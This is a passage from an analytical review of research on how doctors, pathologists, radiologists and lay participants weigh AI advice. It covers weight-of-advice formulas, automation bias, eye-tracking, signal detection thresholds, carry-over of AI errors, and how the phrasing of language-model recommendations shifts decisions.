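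In the simulated ward, doctors changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). Some of these changes may have been second thoughts, which can't be separated from the effect of the advice because no group of doctors chose doses twice without seeing advice. Comparing the changes after safe and unsafe advice is more informative. After unsafe advice, doctors changed the fluid dose half as much as after safe advice, but they changed the vasopressor dose eight times as much.

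Festor and colleagues also calculated the weight of advice and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe recommendations. But unsafe recommendations were further from what doctors would normally prescribe, so a similar weight can change the dose much more. A reviewer who discounts every recommendation by the same proportion is therefore least protected against the most extreme ones. For example, if a doctor gives all advice a weight of 0.3, a recommended vasopressor dose that is 0.03 above the doctor's own raises the dose by about 0.01, while one that is 0.27 above raises it by about 0.08.

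Earlier research had suggested that people give advice less weight when it is far from their own opinion. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments on this question. They measured how far people moved toward the advice, both as a share of the distance and in absolute terms. Both measures are needed in a decision such as drug dosing, because the share alone does not show how much the patient's dose changed.

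When asked whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically, the doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Because the averages include doctors who accepted the unsafe recommendations, they do not establish whether those who rejected one still moved towards it. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. Requests for one rose from 40% before the advice to 57% after unsafe advice, so in a real ward a senior colleague might have caught some of these changes.

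### Tumour-cell estimates

The pathology experiment used tasks with correct answers, unlike the dosing studies. The 28 experts first judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with predictions from a real AI system. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI support, the expert switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, which gives the 7% automation bias rate. That rate is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake, so the rate among cases where the expert was initially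 right and the AI was wrong must have been higher.

By this count, the AI's advice changed more judgements from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Both results are possible because an expert who moves from 5% to 20% when the truth is 22% becomes much more accurate without crossing the threshold. An expert who moves from 26% to 24% when the truth is 27% goes from correct to incorrect. Whether the AI helped depends on whether the laboratory uses the percentage itself or only which side of the threshold it falls on.

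In the statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's number had a weight of 0.44. If a pathologist first estimated 15% and the AI predicted 40%, these weights would put the final estimate at about 26%, leaving aside the model's constant term. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

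Experts gave up correct judgements for wrong advice 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that this difference is only suggestive.

The experts appeared to distinguish good advice from bad. The weight on the AI's advice was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. However, some of this gap would appear even if the experts had ignored the AI. An expert who looks at an image again will tend to get nearer to the truth, and therefore nearer to the AI's estimate when the AI was accurate. No group of experts repeated the task without the AI, so the size of this effect is unknown. It is harder to explain the weight of 0.30 for poor advice this way, so that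 weight is better evidence that seeing the AI's estimate moved the experts towards it.

### How far a reviewer should move

None of these weights shows bias until we know what the right weight would have been. The ideal weight that Bednarik and Schultze give for independent errors is the one that makes the final estimate's error variance as small as possible. Let w be the weight that a reviewer gives to the AI, so that the final estimate is (1 − w) times the reviewer's own estimate plus w times the AI's. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, meaning roughly their typical size, the variance of the final error is:

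(1 − w)² × σ²(human) + w² × σ²(AI)

Giving the AI more weight shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is smallest when the two effects balance, which happens at:

w = σ²(human) ÷ (σ²(human) + σ²(AI))

If the human's errors have a standard deviation of 4 and the AI's have a standard deviation of 2, the best weight to give the AI's advice is 16 ÷ (16 + 4) = 0.8. The table shows the results for other weights.

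| Weight given to the AI | Standard deviation of the final error |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.86 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 (copy it) | 2.00 |

Suppose this reviewer would have said 20, sees the AI's figure of 30, and enters 23. The AI has influenced the reviewer, but the reviewer should have entered 28. By giving the AI's figure a weight of 0.3, the reviewer makes smaller errors than they would alone, but larger errors than if they copied the AI every time.

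If the errors are not independent, because the reviewer and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, combining their estimates cancels out less of the error. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight on the AI's estimate becomes (16 − 4) ÷ (16 + 4 − 8) = 1, and the reviewer's own estimate adds nothing. The formula gives the best policy over many cases, but it will sometimes lead a reviewer away from a correct answer, because the reviewer cannot know in advance which cases the AI has got wrong.

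In the pathology study, the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. If the two were about equally accurate, the formula gives a best weight of about 0.5, so the experts' average of 0.44 was slightly too low. That average would have been right if the AI's typical error was about 13% larger than the experts', which is possible because the AI made large errors on some images. In either case, there is little sign that the experts as a group relied on the AI too much, even though its advice led them to abandon some correct judgements.

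Experts under time pressure had good reason to give the AI more weight, because they were less accurate on their own while the AI's predictions stayed the same. Rosbach and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that hurried experts lean on the AI to reduce their mental load. To estimate roughly how much more weight was justified, suppose that the AI's typical error equalled the experts' unhurried error of 13.6 points. When the countdown raised the experts' error to 15.3 points, the best weight for the AI's predictions would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56. The observed increase, from 0.41 to 0.48, was about the same size.

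### Whether "anchoring" is the right word

Collins objects to calling it "anchoring bias" when people follow an AI's advice. He criticizes two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 training examples on which it was about that accurate. In the main part of the first experiment, the AI was only 58% accurate, partly because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions.

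In the second experiment, which used a similarly weakened AI, workers without AI advice did better than those with it on the cases the AI got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring does harm. Collins replies that the workers could have avoided this harm only by ignoring the AI, which would have been unreasonable given what the researchers had told them. Workers with the AI also did much better on the cases it got right. In his view, the workers were treating the AI's accuracy as credible information, and using such information can be rational even when it leads to a worse decision.

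He adds that the experiments cannot separate anchoring from deference. The workers gave pass-or-fail answers, so the researchers could only see whether they agreed with the AI. A worker who started from the AI's answer and adjusted too little would look the same as one who decided to trust the AI unless there was a clear reason not to.

Collins thinks people more often make the opposite mistake and move too far from good advice. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This result supports his view less than it seems to, because a team can also do worse than its better member when a skilled person follows a poor AI. He also reanalysed data from an experiment in which people could adjust a statistical model's forecasts. In one group that had chosen to use the model, people's changes made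 the forecasts worse.

The objection is a good one against any study that calls every acceptance of wrong advice a bias. It does not explain away the rigged wheel, or the people who moved towards advice that they knew was useless, since neither number deserved any weight. Nor does it settle the intensive-care results. If the doctors could recognise most unsafe recommendations, they had reason to give them much less weight than the safe ones, and the researchers found no significant difference. (With only 76 unsafe trials, they could have missed one.)

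### Underusing the best advisers

To show that people underuse advice, researchers need to know how accurate both the person and the adviser are. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) met this requirement in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* by building the advisers themselves. In two experiments at the University of Milano-Bicocca, 89 participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second and estimated the direction in which some of them were moving. They then saw an artificial adviser's answer and its stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. Answers within 10 degrees of the correct direction counted as accurate.

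The researchers gave each participant seven advisers matched to that participant's performance. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, one was 20 points less accurate, and the others were equally accurate but differed in how confident they were or how well their confidence predicted their accuracy. The researchers also built a statistical model that calculated the best possible final answer from everything the participant knew at that point.

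Across all seven advisers, the average weight of advice was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. It should have been about 0.5, because the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. In the first experiment, participants gave the more accurate adviser more weight, but still less than 0.5. Its advice raised their accuracy by 16 points, the largest gain from any adviser. Yet they finished 12 points below the best possible result and 6 points below the adviser itself, so they would have done better by copying all of its answers. With the least accurate adviser, they finished within about a point of the best possible result.

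Underestimating the best adviser does not seem to explain why people made less than ideal use of advice. Participants in the first experiment did underestimate it, rating it about 10 points more accurate than themselves when the real gap was 20. But when Zonca and colleagues told participants both accuracy figures before the second experiment, their use of advice was no closer to the ideal overall, and they still finished 4 points below the best adviser.

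The researchers attribute the remaining gap partly to egocentric discounting and partly to difficulty applying general knowledge about an adviser to a particular case. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), a public summary of the research, compares this to accepting that an adviser usually knows more than we do, but deciding a little too often that this case is an exception. Participants also responded too strongly to an adviser's general level of confidence, even though it did not predict the adviser's accuracy.

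Judging moving dots is very different from reading a scan, and most reviewers never receive immediate feedback on every case. Participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to change it. Professionals may give AI advice more weight than these volunteers did. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which general practitioners assessing patients' cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54.

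The averages also hide large differences between people. The third of participants whose use of advice was closest to the ideal improved their accuracy by an average of 13 points, and gained even from the least accurate adviser. The third furthest from the ideal gained 0 to 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 points with the least accurate one. Participants whose confidence better predicted whether they were right tended to use advice better, and the most overconfident tended to waste more of it.

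## How a suggestion changes what reviewers look at and how much evidence they require

A reviewer who keeps their first answer has a weight of advice of zero, but the advice may still have affected them. A radiologist who rejects an AI's warning about one part of a scan may have spent less time on the rest of it. A doctor who treats a patient against an AI's advice may still expect the treatment to fail and interpret the results with that expectation. Comparing the answer with the advice can't reveal these effects, so researchers have tracked reviewers' eye movements, asked them what they learned from a series of cases, and estimated how much evidence they need before they say yes.

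### Where reviewers look

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used the same kind of simulated intensive-care ward as the dosing experiment described earlier, and again gave each doctor four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. A large screen showed each recommendation with four different explanations.

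The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so they seem to have noticed that something was unusual. But the researchers found no strong correlation between how much a doctor looked at the advice and how far the doctor moved towards it, though with 19 doctors they could have missed a moderate one. The study therefore provides no evidence that reviewers who study the advice for longer are less influenced by it.

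When the advice was unsafe, most of the doctors' extra looking went to the recommendation itself rather than the explanations. Designers often hope that explanations will expose bad advice, because a doctor who sees a strange dose can check the reasons for it. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but the study was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Reading the explanations more closely might not have helped, because the researchers showed the same explanations for a patient whether the advice was safe or unsafe. The experiment therefore cannot show what doctors would do with an explanation that contained a visible flaw.

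That study provided AI advice for every patient, so it also cannot show whether a suggestion draws attention away from other evidence. Jessie Gommers and colleagues tested this in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). According to HealthDay's news report on the study, *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions. With the AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Focusing the search this way is a good use of time when the AI points to the right places.

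The AI does not always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, asked three radiologists to read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible tumours. When a box was in the right place, the radiologists' eyes reached the tumour 1.3 seconds sooner, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. However, they always read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so their search in the second reading may have been shorter and narrower partly because they had seen the images before.

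The risk arises when the AI misses something, as it did on 12 X-rays that contained a tumour but had no box. One radiologist found eight of these tumours without the AI and only two with it, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with it. The first radiologist's answers matched the boxes on 95% of all images. Three readers and 12 images are too few to estimate how common this is, but the results show that an average can hide a reader who has largely stopped searching independently.

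The breast-screening experiment in *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, points to the same risk. The experiment also tracked the eyes of the readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers caught fewer of these cancers and made fewer fixations, according to AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This fits the account of automation bias as a failure of attention.

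### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. An AI that happens to repeat a reviewer's error could strengthen this bias, because the reviewer then has a second opinion supporting the error and less reason to look again. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues tested this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), using the pathology experiment described earlier. They selected cases in which the expert's estimate of the tumour-cell percentage was wrong by more than five points both before and after the expert saw the AI's number. They then compared cases where the AI's number was close to the expert's first estimate with cases where it was not.

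| AI's number | Cases | Weight on the AI's number | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points, wrong in the same direction | 78 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 139 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts gave the AI more weight when it confirmed their mistakes. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the weights suggest. When the AI's number is close to the expert's first estimate, it is hard to determine statistically which of them the final estimate followed. A simpler measure, the share of the distance to the AI's number that experts moved, differed much less (0.55 against 0.49). An image that misled both the expert and the AI would probably have misled the expert on a second look even without the AI's help.

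The researchers expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but concluded that it reduced it. They measured how strongly the gap between an expert's final estimate and the AI's number grew with the gap between the expert's first estimate and that number. The coefficient was 0.65 without a countdown and 0.56 with one. But if someone gives the AI a fixed weight of w, the final gap is always (1 − w) times the first. The same drop would therefore appear if hurried experts simply raised the AI's weight from 0.35 to 0.44, without changing how they treated advice that agreed with them.

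The higher confidence matters more for second opinions. It was often reasonable, because agreement between two fairly accurate and independent judges is good evidence that both are right, but it becomes a problem when they share a weakness. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier study of recurring ear infections in which almost no doctors changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI agreed with it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. Most of those doctors would presumably have kept their diagnosis without the AI, so the AI may not have caused the errors, but it could have made the doctors less likely to ask a colleague.

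### Contrary outcomes

A suggestion can also affect what reviewers conclude from the evidence they do see. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

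The labels were wrong because the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

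| Drug | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective (105 physicians) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective (105 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless (118 physicians) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless (118 physicians) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians treated more than half of the patients labeled "low sensitivity". If a hospital counted that label as advice not to treat, it would log these decisions as overrides. Yet the physicians still believed that the drug worked less well for these patients, although the outcomes gave them no reason to.

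Part of the explanation may be that the label affected which patients physicians treated, and therefore which outcomes they saw. At the average treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the first group received a drug that worked. A physician who compared those two figures would think the AI was right. The correct comparison was between the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

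This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment 70% of each group recovered whatever the physician did, and the gap between the ratings was just as large. Physicians may instead have judged the drug by how many successes they remembered. They would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the "high sensitivity" group and about eight in the other. Consistent with this, physicians who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients rated the drug as more effective for that group, but they may have used the drug more because they already believed in it.

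The gap between the labels is strong evidence that the labels shaped the physicians' judgements, since each physician rated both groups and the drug's true effect was the same. Nobody received labels from a colleague, so the experiments can't show whether an AI's label has more influence than a colleague's. The belief that a useless drug worked can't be attributed to the AI either, because psychologists have found that people often form this illusion when most patients recover anyway. The ratings of about 70 for the "high sensitivity" patients in both experiments suggest that many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered, without subtracting how often untreated ones did.

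Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors' trust in the labels may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and here they knew nothing else about the disease. If the labels were based on thousands of earlier patients, a doctor could reasonably trust them over 60 new outcomes. But the instructions described the drug as still under development, with no proof yet that it worked, so the doctors had little reason to assume that anyone had tested the labels so thoroughly.

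The experiments don't show how large the effect would be in a clinic. Real doctors know a patient's history and can choose among several treatments, which should help them notice a bad label. But they rarely learn the outcome of a decision straight away, which should make bad labels harder to notice.

### After the AI is gone

People who learn from an AI's suggestions might keep making its errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with students and online volunteers, who judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. The task was easy and the AI was usually right, but it always gave the wrong answer for images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

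In one experiment with 199 people, those who had the AI's help misjudged 35% of these images, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people who had used it still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for the others. Those who had used the AI were also more likely to repeat its error on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which it had never assessed.

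In another experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of the critical images, and still misjudged 33% after it was turned off. Those who started without it misjudged 7%, but this rose to 37% once they had the AI, so having already done the task well did not protect them. Noticing some of the AI's errors was not enough either, since 81% of all participants said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

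The same researchers replicated the effect in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In an experiment with 243 people, they moved the AI's error to images with 60% dark cells and added a group that never used the AI.

| Group | Critical images misjudged while the AI was on | Critical images misjudged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
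| Never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the carry-over, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so this experiment is weak evidence for warnings. Their previous experiment, with 198 people, did find significantly fewer errors among those who had read the warning. The evidence for the carry-over itself is stronger, but it comes from one research group using one simple task, and it covers only the minutes after the AI was switched off. It does not show whether professionals keep an AI's errors for weeks.

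Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a related effect with a different task. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Half of the groups were sad, but the AI classified about 65% of all groups as sad. Participants classified 49.9% as sad before working with the AI. Their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for the same faces, rose from 50.7% sad in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

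People also learned from good advice. When participants in another of the experiments worked with an accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Carry-over is therefore not a bias in itself, and a trainee benefits from picking up the habits of a reliable system.

Working with an AI can change the answers reviewers give before they see its suggestion, which is a problem for before-and-after measures of influence because they treat the first answer as independent. Suppose a pathologist would once have estimated 15% tumour cells but, after months with an AI that gives high estimates, now says 20%. The AI suggests 40% and the pathologist enters 25%. The measured weight of advice is (25 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.25, but measured from the original 15%, it would be 0.4. Recording an answer first can prevent the AI's suggestion on the current case from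 influencing that answer, but it doesn't remove all the effects of suggestions on earlier cases.

### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Two reviewers can be equally good at telling guilty defendants from innocent ones and still convict very different numbers of people, because one requires more evidence than the other. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell cases apart from the amount of evidence required. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer an impression of how strong the evidence is, and that these impressions vary but are stronger on average when the true answer is yes. The reviewer says yes whenever the impression is above a level called the decision threshold.

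Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from yes cases and the average from no cases, in standard deviations. (Earlier, we used "sensitivity" in the medical sense, the share of cancers caught.) The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If c is zero, the threshold is neutral. A reviewer with a negative c says yes on weaker evidence, and one with a positive c requires stronger evidence.

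Researchers calculate both from the hit rate H, the share of yes cases where the reviewer says yes, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of no cases where the reviewer says yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(77%) is about 0.75. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold (c = 0) has a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. If an AI makes this reviewer more willing to say yes, so that c falls to −0.3 but d′ stays at 1.5, the reviewer is no better or worse at telling the cases apart.

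| | c = 0 | c = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| False-alarm rate | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy when half of the cases are yes | 77.3% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy when 1 case in 100 is yes | 77.3% | 67.5% |

With equal numbers of yes and no cases, accuracy changes by only one percentage point, because the extra hits almost make up for the extra false alarms. An experiment that only measured accuracy would probably find no effect. But if these were fraud investigations, the share of innocent claimants under suspicion would have risen from 23% to 33%.

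Most real caseloads are not balanced between yes and no cases. In 10,000 cases of which 100 are yes, the same shift would lead reviewers to catch about eight more yes cases and raise nearly 1,000 more false alarms. Accuracy that stays equal in a balanced experiment may therefore change in a screening clinic.

A lower threshold is not necessarily a worse one. Under this model, the best value of c is:

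c = ln(β) ÷ d′

where β is the ratio of no cases to yes cases, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. With equal numbers of cases and a d′ of 1.5, a c of −0.3 is ideal if a miss is about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. An AI that moved a reviewer there might be correcting an overcautious habit.

Good advice should lower a reviewer's threshold for saying yes when the AI says yes and raise it when the AI says no. Suppose that yes and no cases are equally common, that the AI is right in 70% of each, with errors independent of the reviewer's, and that the reviewer's d′ (the ability to tell yes cases from no cases) is 1.5 without advice. The reviewer's best threshold, c, is then −0.56 when the AI says yes and +0.56 when it says no. Using these thresholds raises the reviewer's accuracy from 77% to 81%. Across all cases, the two shifts cancel out and d′ rises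 to about 1.7. If c falls across a whole caseload and d′ stays the same, the reviewer has only become more willing to say yes.

### Recommendations compared with evidence alone

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets contained misleading words, and the AI's help came from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Some participants had no AI. Others received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternative interpretations. The rest used a "hypothesis-driven" system, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but never recommended an answer.

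The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′, but they had different thresholds (c). People without AI were very cautious, with an estimated c of 1.16, and the table shows how far each design moved c from that value.

| Design | Change in c | Significantly different from no AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 | Yes |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 | Yes |
| Recommendation with alternatives to explore | −0.21 | Yes |
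| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 | No |

A recommendation made people say yes on weaker evidence, and the change was largest among those who also received an explanation. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds further between the ten training puzzles and the ten test puzzles. The hypothesis-driven group did not lower its threshold further, but it took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group given only a recommendation.

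Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". They have fairly good evidence that recommendations lowered the threshold, but not that the change was for the worse. Even the group with explanations had a c of about 0.8, so they still required much more evidence than a neutral reviewer would. If yes and no puzzles were about equally common and the two kinds of error were equally bad, the AI moved people closer to the ideal threshold.

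The contrast between the two kinds of AI is also less clear than the pattern of significant and non-significant results implies. The plain recommendation and the hypothesis-driven system differed by 0.10, which is less than twice the standard error of each figure (about 0.06). Only the recommendation with an explanation differed clearly from the system that gave no recommendation.

The paper also argues that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′ but did not differ in threshold. That comparison does not test whether the AI shifted knowledgeable people's thresholds less. The participants were also laypeople, who each judged 20 word puzzles with nothing at stake. Trials in the workplace would be needed to show whether a recommendation would lower the threshold of a fraud investigator or a radiologist, who sees thousands of cases and is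 accountable for mistakes.

### The threshold for accepting advice

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to the decision whether to accept the AI's advice. A hit now means accepting correct advice, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Here d′ measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice, and c measures their general reluctance to accept advice.

Some of the earlier results can also be read this way. In the hotel-review experiment, the hit rate is relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus relative self-reliance. For the surgeons, the hit rate is the share of correct overlays they accepted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong overlays they accepted.

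| Experiment | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews, AI's answer only | 30% | 28% | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 39% | 31% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Surgeons, cutting overlays | 77% | 61% | 0.47 | −0.50 |

The positive c for the hotel reviews suggests that participants resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted advice in general. The highlighted words seem to have made them readier to accept whatever the AI said, as well as slightly better at judging it. The surgeons were better at recognising good advice but accepted most of what they saw. (Their c is not directly comparable with the others, because the hotel-review figures leave out cases where the person had already given the AI's answer.)

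According to the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. A readiness to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is more accurate. Urging surgeons to be more sceptical would not by itself make them better at telling correct overlays from wrong ones. If their threshold c rose from −0.50 to 0 and their sensitivity d′ stayed at 0.47, they would accept 41% of the wrong overlays instead of 61%, but also only 59% of the correct ones instead of 77%.

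## What the wording of language-model advice adds

Most of the advice in the experiments so far was a number, a label or a mark on an image. A language model writes sentences, which can influence a reviewer in more ways. Suppose a fraud-detection system gives a benefit claim a risk score of 70 out of 100. A language model with the same file might write that the claimant moved house twice last year, that the stated rent is unusually low for the area, and that the claim should probably be refused. The model has picked two facts out of perhaps fifty, put them first as reasons, and expressed a degree of certainty. The caseworker can reject the recommendation and still ask about the rent, or copy the sentence about the moves into the decision letter.

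To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the answer the same and change only how the model expresses it. This is difficult because a model asked for a different kind of text often gives a different answer too.

### Instructions and descriptions

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of wording with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, all about men in a mental-health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

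Some participants had no AI, and others received advice from a language model. In some groups the model was biased, because the researchers had trained it to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The table shows how much an instruction to call the police, or a flag for risk of violence, multiplied the odds that participants would call them.

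| Advice | Clinicians | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Instruction, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 (not significant) | 0.99 (not significant) |

Without AI, participants showed no significant bias. With instructions from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and about 1.5 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With flags from the same model, neither difference was significant.

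The results are strong evidence that people followed the biased model's instructions more than its flags, but weaker evidence that flags prevent racial disparities. The clinicians' odds ratio for African-American men was 1.54 with instructions and 1.12 with flags, and the margins of error overlap widely. Flags also seem to have reduced the influence of the unbiased model, which is a drawback if its advice is good.

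The two versions differed in content as well as tone. A reviewer who sees a flag learns that there is a risk of violence, but still has to decide how much risk justifies calling the police. With an instruction, that threshold is already set. When the model favoured medical help, participants who received flags saw nothing, whereas the others saw a recommendation to send it.

Later experiments with doctors do not show that less directive advice is generally better. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested three kinds of advice on 228 critical-care physicians. The AI, which was not a language model, estimated the risk of death under each treatment from the records of similar patients. The researchers chose six complex cases, and a panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment for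 each case without seeing the AI's output. Any treatment with the panel's highest rating counted as optimal.

| Advice | Physicians' choices that were optimal | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given a list of options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians' own judgement. No format differed significantly from having no advice. The formats differed in information as well as wording, since a list of the worst treatments does not identify the best one.

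Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for unaided physicians, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, 39% of them chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different use of vasopressors, compared with 26% of physicians without AI. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think it explains how physicians did so much better than the advice. The increase from 26% to 39% could be due to chance, but an override log would miss such an effect because it would list these choices as rejections.

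Lists of options to avoid also influenced physicians, although they contained no instructions about what to do. When a list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose those treatments 4% of the time, compared with 16% without AI.

Some designers go further and provide only evidence, without a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, a 2024 experiment, found that such a system did not improve people's decisions compared with AI recommendations or no AI. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on 35 medical providers, who had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI either summarised the patient's information or added a recommendation to the summary. Providers made significantly more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation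 than with no AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the results for the two versions did not differ significantly.

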